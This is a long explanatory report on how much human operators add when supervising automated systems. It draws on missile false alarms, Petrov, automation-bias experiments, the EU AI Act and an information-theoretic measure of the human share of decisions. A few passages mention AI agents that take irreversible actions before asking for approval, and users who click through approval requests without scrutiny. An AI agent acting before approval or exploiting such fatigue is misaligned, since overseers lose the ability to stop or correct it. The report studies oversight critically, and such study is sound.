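# How much independent control human operators add to systems that rely on machine inputs

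## How people supervise machines and what independent control means

In supervisory control, a machine does a task and a person monitors it, approves its output or can overrule it. An airline pilot supervises an autopilot, a radiologist reads X-ray images that software has already marked, a judge sees a computed risk score before ruling on parole, and a programmer approves the commands that a software agent proposes. In this report, the operator is the person in any such arrangement.

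Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberate monitoring and intervention by people to reduce a system's risks sufficiently. They judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. An attentive operator with a working stop button can still fall short of this standard, because the outcomes must be better than those the machine would have produced alone.

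### Stages and roles

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Within one system, each stage can be automated to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic.

When two aircraft are on converging paths, radar and transponders gather their positions, and software projects their tracks and predicts that they will meet. A controller then chooses which aircraft should climb, and a pilot flies the climb. The controller relies on the projected tracks, so if a transponder has sent the wrong altitude, the error carries over into the decision, even though people make that decision and carry it out. Arguments about human control tend to concern deciding and acting, although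 most of what the operator knows is determined earlier, when machines gather and process the data.

Operators usually have one of two roles, which differ in what happens if the operator does nothing. The process stops and waits if the operator's job is to approve each action, but the machine carries on if the job is to watch and step in. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call the approver a "gate" and the watcher a "switch"; the more common labels are "in the loop" and "on the loop". They point out that the scale of automation levels used by Parasuraman and colleagues moves from the first role to the second in a single step, from a computer that acts if the human approves to one that allows a limited time for a veto. After that step, an inattentive operator lets the action go ahead instead of holding it up.

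The same person can hold both roles. In a car that requires confirmation before changing lanes but picks its own route, the driver approves the lane changes and monitors the routing. If the car also brakes by itself in an emergency, the driver has neither role in the braking, because it is over too quickly for anyone to correct. Baum and Laux note, however, that someone could adjust the braking's sensitivity beforehand.

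Each role can fail in its own way. An operator acting as a gate has to respond to every request, but can do so without judging it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue" among users of AI agents, which are programs that carry out many steps on a user's behalf. These users click through so many requests that they stop looking closely at what they are approving. An operator acting as a switch has to stay vigilant while having nothing to do most of the time. With agents, people can no longer approve every action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends combining approval at selected points, live monitoring and review in batches, with the amount of human checking set by how risky and how reversible an action is.

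How much the operator can contribute also matters. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, use the example of a route planner. If it offers one route, the driver can only accept or reject it. If it offers several, the driver finishes the computation by choosing. If it prompts the driver to enter when they have to arrive and what they are carrying, and adapts to the answers, the driver shapes the result throughout. Only the first version is what they call trivial monitoring, where the person can stop the process but not otherwise affect it. Being able to stop the process is sometimes enough, as when a robot arm is about to crush a hand, but it is much less useful in an aircraft that still has to land.

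### Three things that go by the name of control

Being "in control" of a machine can mean having the authority to overrule it, which a law or a job description can confer. It can also mean being able to overrule it in practice, before its output takes effect, or having information from another source that gives some ground for disagreeing with it. A person can have some of these without the others. The driver of the self-braking car may have the right to overrule the brakes but no time to do it. A doctor may have the authority and time to overrule a computed risk score but no other information about the patient. A nurse at the bedside may have that information but lack the authority.

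Much of the writing on oversight deals with the gap between operators' authority and their ability. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to make a difference, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control (including the ability to stay attentive), and the right intentions. They warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or interventions that the workplace ignores by default. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) adds that if a software agent has already done something irreversible by the time it asks the operator, its request is only a notification.

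European law shows the same gap. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". On a natural reading, this means a person must take part in the decision, and someone who approves every output without checking it satisfies that wording. Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight. Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared person monitoring a system under Article 14 may protect people better than someone who gives perfunctory approval under Article 22.

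Information is the hardest of the three to define. Sterz and colleagues require only that the operator know enough, whatever the source, so the machine's own display could meet their condition as long as it is right. But the operator is needed most when the display is wrong. Baum and Laux come closer by asking whether the operator could, in principle, have reached the same judgement by independent means. They think a judge with a risk score could, since the judge also has the case file and the law. A surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only through a computer-generated overlay could not. An intensive-care clinician could not quite do so either, after working with an early-warning system for so long that they have adopted its picture of a dangerous patient and still use it even when overriding an alert.

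They say that this is a matter of degree. The judge is perhaps a less clear example than they suggest, because a judge who has other sources may not use them. They themselves cite experiments by Green and Chen in which risk scores systematically altered people's decisions and sometimes made them worse.

### Errors that coincide

Independence here means the degree to which the operator's errors are unrelated to the machine's. It does not refer to the operator's strength of character or to who employs them.

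Suppose a machine measures 1,000 metal parts, passes or fails each one, and gets 100 of them wrong. An inspector measures every part again with a separate gauge and also gets one in ten wrong, at random. The machine and the inspector will both be wrong on only about 10 parts. Every other error shows up as a disagreement, which a third measurement could settle.

Without a gauge, the inspector has only the machine's printout to check. A line that reads "20.0 mm, pass" looks the same whether the part is really 20.0 mm across or 20.4. The inspector might catch a few slips, such as a "pass" next to a figure outside the permitted range. If the machine makes 100 errors and the inspector catches 5 this way, the other 95 go through with the inspector's approval as well as the machine's. A more diligent inspector would hardly do better, because nothing on the printout distinguishes those 95 lines from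 correct ones.

Most operators are only partly independent of the machine, because they see its output as well as something else, such as the view from the cockpit window. Engineers have a formula for how quickly the benefit of a second safeguard shrinks as it shares more errors with the first. Mitchell and colleagues write that, for AI agents too, a human in the loop helps only "if the human can independently see into the loop".

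### Saves and spoils

With the second gauge, the inspector disagrees with the machine on about 180 parts. The machine is wrong on 90 of these and the inspector is wrong on the other 90. If there is no third measurement and the inspector's word is final, the factory ends up with 100 wrong parts, the same number it started with. The independent gauge made it possible to correct the machine's errors, but when the two disagreed, the inspector had no way of knowing which was wrong.

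So any account of what operators add has to keep track of four events.

| | Operator accepts | Operator overrules |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | Correct outcome, which the operator has not changed | Spoil: a right output becomes a wrong one |
| Machine wrong | The error goes through | Save: a wrong output becomes a right one |

An override is any decision by the operator that differs from what the machine advised or was doing. The catch rate is the share of the machine's wrong outputs that the operator corrects, and the spoil rate is the share of its right outputs that the operator turns into errors. The inspector with the gauge has a catch rate of 90% and a spoil rate of 10%, but because the machine was right nine times as often as it was wrong, the inspector introduces as many errors as they correct.

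The table leaves out cases with more than two possible answers, where an operator can replace one wrong answer with another, which is neither a save nor a spoil. It also counts all errors equally, although a missed cancer is more serious than an unnecessary second scan.

A small number of overrides also does not prove that an operator is useless. Baum and Laux observe that an operator who rightly leaves an output alone does not change it, but still provides assurance because they would have stopped it if it had been defective. This is hard to study because a vigilant operator and a sleeping one leave the same record until the machine makes an error.

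### Omission, commission, bias and complacency

Operators make some mistakes that they would not make without the machine. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on a series of experiments, distinguishes two kinds. An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning of it. A commission error happens when a person follows a wrong instruction or warning from the machine without checking it against other evidence, or despite evidence that contradicts it.

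In one experiment, 80 undergraduates flew simulated flights in which they had to track a target, watch gauges and report waypoints. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these participants that the aid could fail but the gauges never did. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong directions on another six. People with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while people without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed its wrong directions an average of 3.92 times out of six, even though the gauges in front of them were accurate.

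The group with the aid still did better overall, with about 89% of responses correct against 84% for the group without it. Its members also underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at around 82% when it was 94%. The participants were students using a simulator while keeping up a demanding tracking task, so the size of the effect may not carry over to professionals. But the results suggest that people can rely on a machine when they shouldn't, even if they don't overestimate how reliable it is.

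Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than its accuracy warrants. Complacency is a related term for feeling at ease with the machine and checking the raw evidence too little. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), both affect experts as well as novices. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, and simple practice doesn't remove it. Training and instructions don't prevent automation bias either.

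Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, object that using the word "complacency" blames the operator for what may be a property of the tool. They studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. A tool that marks more real cancers usually marks more harmless spots too, and a radiologist who spends time explaining those away has less time to search the rest of the image. The radiologist can then miss a cancer without having trusted the software too much. In their data, the software increased some mammogram readers' errors on some cases, and this could happen even among readers who said they distrusted it.

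### Sensitivity

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures how well a person or a machine can tell two kinds of case apart, such as harmless and dangerous ones. Suppose every case is scored by how suspicious it looks. The scores of the harmless cases form a bell curve, and those of the dangerous cases form an overlapping curve of the same shape, centred on a higher score. d′ is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations, the usual measure of such a curve's width. At a d′ of 0 the curves coincide and the observer is guessing. If the observer raises the alarm for every score above the midpoint between the peaks, a d′ of 1 gives the right answer for about 69% of each kind of case, and a d′ of 2 for about 84%.

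Moving the fence changes the kind of error without changing d′. Further along the road it produces fewer false alarms and more misses. One of the mechanisms that Alberdi and colleagues propose is a shift of this sort: a radiologist who has the software may require stronger signs of cancer before recalling a patient whose image carries no mark, and so may miss more cancers while seeing just as well as before. (Doctors use "sensitivity" for something else, the share of diseased patients that a test detects, which does change when the fence moves.)

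### Two questions and four positions

The remaining factual questions are how much the operator changes the outcome when most of what they know comes from the machine, and whether their interventions prevent more errors than they cause.

One view is that the human operator is a safeguard, able to notice what lies outside the machine's inputs and to take over when it fails. A second is that the operator mostly repeats the machine, so the human share, the part of the variation in outcomes that the machine's output does not explain, is small. A third is that overruling a good machine adds errors, because most of the outputs an operator could change were already right. A fourth is that people can be a real check, but only where someone has deliberately made them independent by giving them information, time and methods that do not fail when the machine does.

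## The case that the human is a safeguard the machine lacks

The first position treats the operator as a protection that engineers cannot build into the machine. In June 1980, a faulty computer twice in four days showed American commanders a Soviet missile attack that did not exist. Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, took a strong form of this position in *False Missile Alerts* (1980), which advised President Carter on how to answer questions about the incidents. Brown wrote that automated warning would sometimes mislead, so the Defense Department had made "human safeguards an integral element" of the system. He was confident that those safeguards would catch every false alert, whatever its cause.

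A more careful version of the argument is that engineers build a machine for the conditions they expect, and outside those conditions it can fail without any sign of trouble. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which checks how EU institutions use personal data, gives the example of a Tesla on autopilot that failed in 2016 to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky. The machine may not hand over control in such cases, because it may have no way to detect that it is outside the conditions it was built for.

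People also have information that the machine lacks. For instance, a program that assesses benefit claims uses income records, while a caseworker may hear about hardship that no record shows. Because they use different information, they will tend to make mistakes on different cases. An operator with the authority to stop the machine will therefore prevent some of its errors from taking effect.

If the machine is wrong in a share *m* of cases and the operator catches a share *c* of those errors, uncaught machine errors remain in a share *m*(1 − *c*) of cases, which is smaller than *m* whenever *c* is above zero. The operator doesn't have to be fully independent, or even very good, for this to hold. Even the inspector with only a printout to check has a catch rate above zero.

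Brown's version sets *c* at 1, a much stronger claim. The formula also leaves out spoils, so it doesn't show that outcomes improve overall. To show that, a defender must also argue that operators rarely interfere when the machine is right, or that a needless stop does little harm compared with the failure it might have prevented.

### The American false warnings of 1979 and 1980

The best-documented evidence for the position comes from missile warning. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes how the American system worked. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's motor, and ground radars then tracked the missile. Because the two kinds of sensor relied on different physical effects, officers could check one against the other. The data went to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD)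 in Colorado, whose computers analysed it and sent the results to three other command posts, including one in the Pentagon and one belonging to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers. The satellites and the newer submarine-warning radar also sent data directly to all four posts.

On 3 October 1979, one of three radars on the West Coast indicated with "high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile that would land off Oregon. William Odom, a White House military aide, joined the emergency call at four in the morning. He wrote that day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that procedure technically required the Pentagon's duty officer to bring in the defence secretary and the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. The officer considered doing so but held back, because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted moment of impact was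 passing. The radar had picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit. The lack of confirmation from the other radars gave the officer separate evidence, but he used his own judgement to decide that it outweighed the procedure.

Five weeks later, on 9 November, a simulated attack from a test appeared on NORAD's live display, and the staff could not at first tell it from a real one. According to Brown's account to Carter, which Odom passed on with *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), the error came to light because the display conflicted with the sensors. It showed over 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites showed no matching launches. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed such anomalies within a minute. Brown said it took under six minutes to reach a firm verdict, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's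 *November 9, 1979* puts it at eight.

That left the officers to decide whether to believe the display or the sensors. Doubting the display was not hard, since a raid of that size would have had to escape two kinds of sensor at once. But the officers did not prevent every reaction. Forden reports in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that at least ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president. After months of testing, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), could not say whether a person, the computer or both had caused the failure.

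At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display falsely showed two submarine-launched missiles, and the count soon jumped to 200. SAC's officers telephoned NORAD, where the screens showed no missiles. About twelve minutes after SAC's display first showed missiles, the Pentagon's began to show different ones. Hart and Goldwater list three observations that led the officers to reject the data: the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the command posts' displays differed. The cause was a faulty chip that randomly replaced zeros with 2s in the routine messages NORAD sent out.

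The sensors that had detected nothing and the screens that conflicted were evidence from outside the faulty display. To reject the numbers as implausible, operators had to know what an attack should look like, and that knowledge is closer to the safeguard that defenders of the position have in mind.

Even so, SAC had already ordered its bomber crews to start their engines, because its duty officer had instructions to do so on any indication of attack. At the Pentagon, the duty officer called a higher-level conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Standing procedure required the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for take-off when that conference was called, and it took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack.

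Brzezinski had great authority during one false alarm but no separate evidence. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes a memoir in which the former official Robert Gates recalls that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then rang again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and he was a minute from calling the president when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive dates the call to 9 November, but Forden says that alarm started shortly before 9 a.m. The hour therefore fits 3 June better, although the exercise tape Gates remembered points to November. On either date, Brzezinski could test the report only by waiting for the people who had the sensor data.

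Hart and Goldwater concluded that "the human part correctly evaluated" what the electronics got wrong. That is fair, but the officers' decisive evidence came from other machines, and NORAD's main computer already had it. A program could have compared the outgoing messages with the sensor data, and NORAD later added such programs.

NORAD's officers did better than the first attempt at an automatic fix. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) records that technicians changed the software after 3 June so that it would recognise a repeat of the error. When the fault recurred on 6 June, the new software failed to identify it, but the officers immediately declared that they had no confidence in the displays. An automatic check covers the faults its programmers thought of, while the officers could compare any information they had, including what they heard by telephone.

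NORAD's managers also began requiring SAC's duty officer, under most conditions, to compare the direct sensor data with NORAD's version before alerting the bombers. In June, the officer had been in a position to serve as a safeguard, but the orders had left no room to do so.

### Petrov and the Soviet satellites

The Soviet case is more famous and much less clear. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new early-warning satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. According to Forden, the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields had lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight towards the sensor. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge at the bunker that monitored the satellites, judged the alarm false and reported it as false.

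This time the sensor itself was at fault, so checking its raw data could not settle the matter as it had for the Americans. Petrov reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with only five missiles, and his superiors had repeatedly told him to expect a massive strike. He also distrusted the satellite system, which he knew had flaws. Both reasons came from his own knowledge, but neither was proof. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* quotes an interview in which he spoke of "a funny feeling in my gut".

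Petrov may also have had some outside evidence. He told the BBC that a group of satellite radar operators had registered no missiles, though the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* describes them as only a support service. The PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a polemical Russian article, notes that he said in some interviews that he was forbidden to use the operators' information, and in others that their failure to confirm the launches helped him decide. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that ground radar showed nothing unusual. But ground radar could have detected real missiles only some minutes after launch, so the lack of early detections would not have told him much.

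Of these warnings, Petrov's is the best example of a person using knowledge that the machine lacked. But a different false alarm could easily have misled him. Forden thinks that if the reflected sunlight had looked like hundreds of launches, the Soviet Union might have fired its missiles by mistake. Petrov's reasoning would not have exposed the simulated attack of November 1979, because it looked like the opening of a war. The Americans could dismiss it because a second set of sensors showed no attack, which an officer with no knowledge of strategy could also have seen.

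Petrov also had no veto. Peace Magazine notes that the alert had already gone automatically to the general staff, which is hard to reconcile with Forden's statement that Petrov refused to pass it on. According to the PIR Center, his duty was to report the signal to a higher centre, which would check it against other sensors before informing the leaders who could order a launch. Soviet forces also seem to have planned to retaliate only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Petrov gave his superiors a correct judgement when the computer's output was wrong, but nobody knows whether they would have reached the same judgement without him.

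### How the law adopts the position

EU legislators have since treated the human overseer as a last safeguard, much as Brown did. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain despite the Act's other requirements.

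The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret the output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, decide not to use the system, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

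Most of Article 14 concerns the overseer's authority and understanding. It does not generally require the overseer to have evidence from a source other than the machine. The closest it comes is a rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list, where at least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. That rule has exceptions in policing and border control, and two people who look at the same poor image may well make the same mistake.

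Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to no later than 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and no later than 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires businesses that provide "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care, energy and lending, to arrange for people to manage and supervise it. The government said it would wait at least a year before imposing fines.

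### Can people do what the rules assume?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) is the best-known attack on such policies. Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and compared their assumptions with research on how people use algorithmic advice. He concluded that people are largely unable to perform the oversight the policies require.

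Green also thinks policies that require human oversight do harm. An agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say, and that official then takes the blame for failures that began with the agency or the vendor. He would put the burden of proof on the agency, which would have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would also have a say before the agency went ahead.

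The EDPS broadly supports human oversight but gives an example of how ineffective it can be. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades after the pandemic stopped exams, and around 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. The EDPS adds that even an operator who has that power may hesitate to use it, for fear that the machine will prove to be right.

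A defender of the human safeguard can reply that Green studied a hard setting. An official with a risk score and a case file has no equivalent of the second sensor, and may wait years to learn whether a decision was right, if they ever do. The missile-warning officers had separate data, regular practice and an answer within minutes. This reply seems right, but it supports the position only for some workplaces. It doesn't justify a law that imposes the same duty on all of them, and a defender who makes it more or less accepts Green's demand for evidence case by case.

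In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price object to the reasoning behind adding a human as a safeguard. Policymakers see that an algorithm is bad at something people are good at, so they add a person. The professors call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after engineers' old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers assume the strengths will add up, but a combined system has problems of its own. A slow human can hold back a fast algorithm, or a fast algorithm can leave the human no time to think. The three professors disagree about how far to trust algorithms (Crootof calls Price's view "Pollyannaish" in a footnote), so their argument doesn't depend on a low opinion of either humans or algorithms.

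The European Data Protection Supervisor gives the Boeing 737 MAX as an example. Boeing gave the aircraft software that adjusted the stabiliser automatically, and assumed that pilots would handle anything unusual. When the software pushed the nose down unexpectedly, inadequately trained pilots who could see little of what it was doing struggled to override it. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019. The pilots may well have had the general flying skill Boeing was counting on, but the software had changed the task they needed it for.

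Crootof and colleagues would keep the person but want lawmakers to regulate the whole arrangement, including the interface, the training and the organisation around it. They cite the regulation of railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as successes, and the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act as an example of what to avoid. A defender of the safeguard position can accept nearly all of this. The American warning system was an arrangement of that kind, with several command posts, direct sensor feeds and a set procedure for conferring. But the defender has to give up the idea that the operator alone provides the safeguard.

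They also separate the jobs that a law might want a person to do. Besides correcting errors, a person may be there to take responsibility, to treat someone with dignity, or to slow a process down. These reasons could justify a rule that requires a human judge even if the judge never improved on the algorithm's accuracy, but nobody should then count the judge as a protection against the algorithm's errors.

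### Famous rescues as evidence

The warnings of 1979 to 1983 are well known because they ended well and because an error would have been catastrophic. People don't retell the cases in which an operator approved a wrong output that did little damage, and spoils rarely make good stories. The famous cases can therefore show that saves happen, which is all the modest version of the argument needs, but not how often. Estimating a catch rate requires counting ordinary operations, as researchers have done with airline pilots' interventions.

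Every missile-warning alarm so far has been false. Hart and Goldwater report that between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 147 conferences on detections that might have threatened North America. Since no attack ever came, an officer who dismissed every alarm without looking at the data would have been right every time. The record therefore can't show how well the officers would have told a real attack from a false one, and they never had the chance to make the worst kind of mistaken override, which would be to dismiss a real attack.

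Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause people to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" in the command posts after the officers had decided that the June data were wrong, and asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that came after stray data.

The calm of the period may also have helped. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that officials might have been jumpier, and might have launched bombers or worse, if the false alarms had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis. Brown was confident that people would catch every false alert, but he based this on a handful of alarms, none of which had coincided with such an event.

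## The case that the human mostly repeats the machine

The second position starts from the work that automation leaves for people. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that engineers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. In the process plants she wrote about, the operator's remaining jobs were to monitor the machine for faults and take over when it failed. She argued that automation makes both jobs harder.

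Vigilance studies have found that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Engineers therefore add an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails, and an operator who has seen it work for months will not be looking for a failure. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic controllers can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until they no longer can.

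Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. Operators usually take over because something is already wrong, so they need more skill than normal. They also need to know what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to step in suddenly has no time for that. Bainbridge reported a concern that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them manually, and that later generations would lack them.

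She also thought that monitoring a computer's decisions was, in some cases, "an impossible task". A computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, so nobody can check its working in real time. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if engineers installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why that judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

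This goes a little too far, because checking an answer can be easier than producing it. The missile-warning officers of 1980 asked whether any sensor had detected a missile instead of repeating NORAD's analysis. Her objection is much stronger when the operator has no second source to consult.

Most of the operators Bainbridge describes fall short through inattention or lack of practice, which suggests that better operators would contribute more. But Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, argue that even a perfectly attentive and rational operator should usually do what an accurate machine recommends.

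### Measuring the human share

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) measure the operator's contribution with entropy (H), a quantity from information theory that expresses in bits how uncertain an outcome is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. If the coin lands heads nine times in ten, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, because anyone who guesses heads will usually be right. A two-headed coin has an entropy of 0. Entropy is the sum of *p* log₂ *p* over all possible outcomes, with the sign changed, where *p* is the probability of each outcome.

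Let Y be the machine's output and X the operator's choice. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains about the operator's choice once the machine's output is known. The human share is the fraction of the original uncertainty that remains:

human share = H(X|Y) / H(X)

Douer and Meyer call this "responsibility", meaning causal contribution, not guilt. The share is 0 if the machine's output always determines what the operator does, and 1 if the output doesn't help predict the operator's choice.

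The numerator is easiest to calculate as H(X|Y) = H(X,Y) − H(Y), where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the two taken together. (An equation in Douer and Meyer's *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) subtracts H(X) instead, which is a misprint.)

Suppose a machine outputs yes in 50 cases out of 100, and the operator reverses 10% of its yeses and 10% of its nos. The two agree on yes in 45 cases and on no in 45, and the operator reverses 5 yeses and 5 nos. The joint entropy of the operator's decisions and the machine's outputs, H(X,Y), is then 1.47 bits. Subtracting the machine's entropy, H(Y), which is 1 bit, leaves 0.47 bits. The operator also says yes half the time, so H(X) is 1 bit and the operator's independent share is 0.47. If the operator reverses only 2% of the yeses and 2% of the nos, the share is 0.14.

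The share therefore differs from the percentage of decisions that the operator changes. An operator with a share of 0.47 changed 10% of decisions, and in this example an operator with a share of 0.2 would overrule the machine about 3% of the time.

### What a perfect operator would do

Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a weapon system that classifies each object it detects as a target or a non-target. The machine and the operator observe different properties of the object, such as its electromagnetic signature and its appearance, and their observations are uncorrelated. The operator knows how accurate the machine is, combines the two pieces of evidence perfectly and has the final word, which is a better position than most real operators are in.

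Such an operator uses two thresholds, refusing to engage an object the machine classifies as a target only on strong evidence that it isn't one, and engaging an object the machine classifies as a non-target only on strong evidence that it is a target. The more accurate the machine is, the stronger the evidence the operator needs to overrule it, and the less often the operator will see such evidence.

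In Douer and Meyer's calculations, the human share falls below 20% once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and is close to zero when it is three times as sensitive. When the two are equally sensitive, the share is 40–60% if both are good and 60–80% if both are poor, because a poor machine gives the operator little reason to change their mind.

These figures apply to operators with evidence of their own. If an operator knows only the machine's yes or no and responds to it by a consistent rule, their share is exactly zero, however hard they think.

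The share can be higher when the operator and the machine's designers disagree about which errors matter more. If the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, the share is under 10% when both require similar evidence before calling something a target, and 40–50% when their requirements differ by a factor of more than ten. A rational operator then gives the machine less weight, even though it is better at telling targets apart, because its designers set it to serve different priorities.

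In the model, it makes no difference whether the operator supervises the machine's decisions or makes the decisions with its advice, since the information is the same in both roles. In practice, the role does seem to matter. *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making* (Saad and Meyer, 2025) reports an experiment in which 400 participants contributed less when they supervised the machine's decisions than when it only advised them.

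Douer and Meyer conclude that policies of keeping a human in the loop are misleading if they don't account for what that human can add. They see a choice between letting very capable systems run without an operator and limiting the use of such systems. Keeping an operator in these systems as a compromise may, in their view, produce operators who are there only to satisfy a regulation. They also warn that people with little to contribute may interfere more than they should to feel involved.

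### Do people behave as the model predicts?

Douer and Meyer tested the model on 60 students who played the part of factory inspectors. In each trial, students saw a rectangle that represented an item and a red or green light that showed how an automated aid had classified it. Defective items were longer on average than intact ones, but the lengths overlapped, so students could not be certain from length alone. By changing the overlap, the experimenters gave half the students a sensitivity of 1 and the other half a sensitivity of 2.3. Every student worked with a weak aid, which had a sensitivity of 1, and a strong aid, which had a sensitivity of 2.3.

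| Student's d′ | Aid's d′ | Optimal share | Actual share | Best possible joint d′ | Actual joint d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The model was fairly accurate except when weak observers had a strong aid. Those students should have had a 12% share of the decision but took 46%. Their sensitivity with the aid was 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the aid alone, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangle and copy the aid's light.

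A second experiment, with 30 students, repeated this condition and found a share of 43%. The thresholds that Douer and Meyer report for it allow an estimate of how the extra independence affected errors. A perfect operator with such poor evidence would have departed from the light on one or two items in 100. The students departed from it on about ten, correcting roughly four errors and introducing roughly six. The light alone would have made 12 or 13 errors per 100 items, and the students made 14 or 15.

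The same 30 students also used an aid that was just as sensitive but much more cautious. It flagged 99.6% of the defective items and 65% of the intact ones. The model predicted that the students would take a 73% share, and they took 85%. With the aid, their sensitivity was 1.0, no better than they could have achieved from the rectangles alone. A green light from this aid meant a 99% chance that the item was intact, but the students made little use of that information.

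These results support the model's claim about what operators should do more than they support the claim that people do repeat the machine, because the weak observers repeated it too little. Skitka's undergraduates followed their aid too readily, but they were busy with a tracking task, while Douer and Meyer's students had up to 30 seconds to look at a single rectangle. The experimenters had also told these students to compare two systems the factory might buy, which may have encouraged them to rely on what they saw themselves.

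### Why a larger share is not always better

Independence in this statistical sense is different from benefit. An operator who ignores the machine and tosses a coin has a share of 1, the highest possible, but is right half the time.

The parts factory inspectors are a more realistic example of the same point. The figures here assume that the machine passes half the parts. The inspector with a separate gauge disagrees with the machine on 18% of parts, which gives a share of about 0.68, but leaves the factory with as many wrong parts as before. The inspector with only a printout overrules the machine on 5 parts in 1,000, which gives a share of about 0.05, but prevents five errors per 1,000 parts. Whether disagreeing reduces errors depends on how often the machine is right compared with the person, which is the subject of the third position.

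A low share is also hard to interpret, because a fully independent inspector can get the same score as one who nearly always copies the machine. Suppose an inspector uses a gauge and never looks at the machine's output. If the gauge and the machine are each right 99% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on about 98% of parts because both are usually right, and the inspector's share will be 0.14. A second inspector who copies the machine but departs from it at random on 2% of parts gets the same share.

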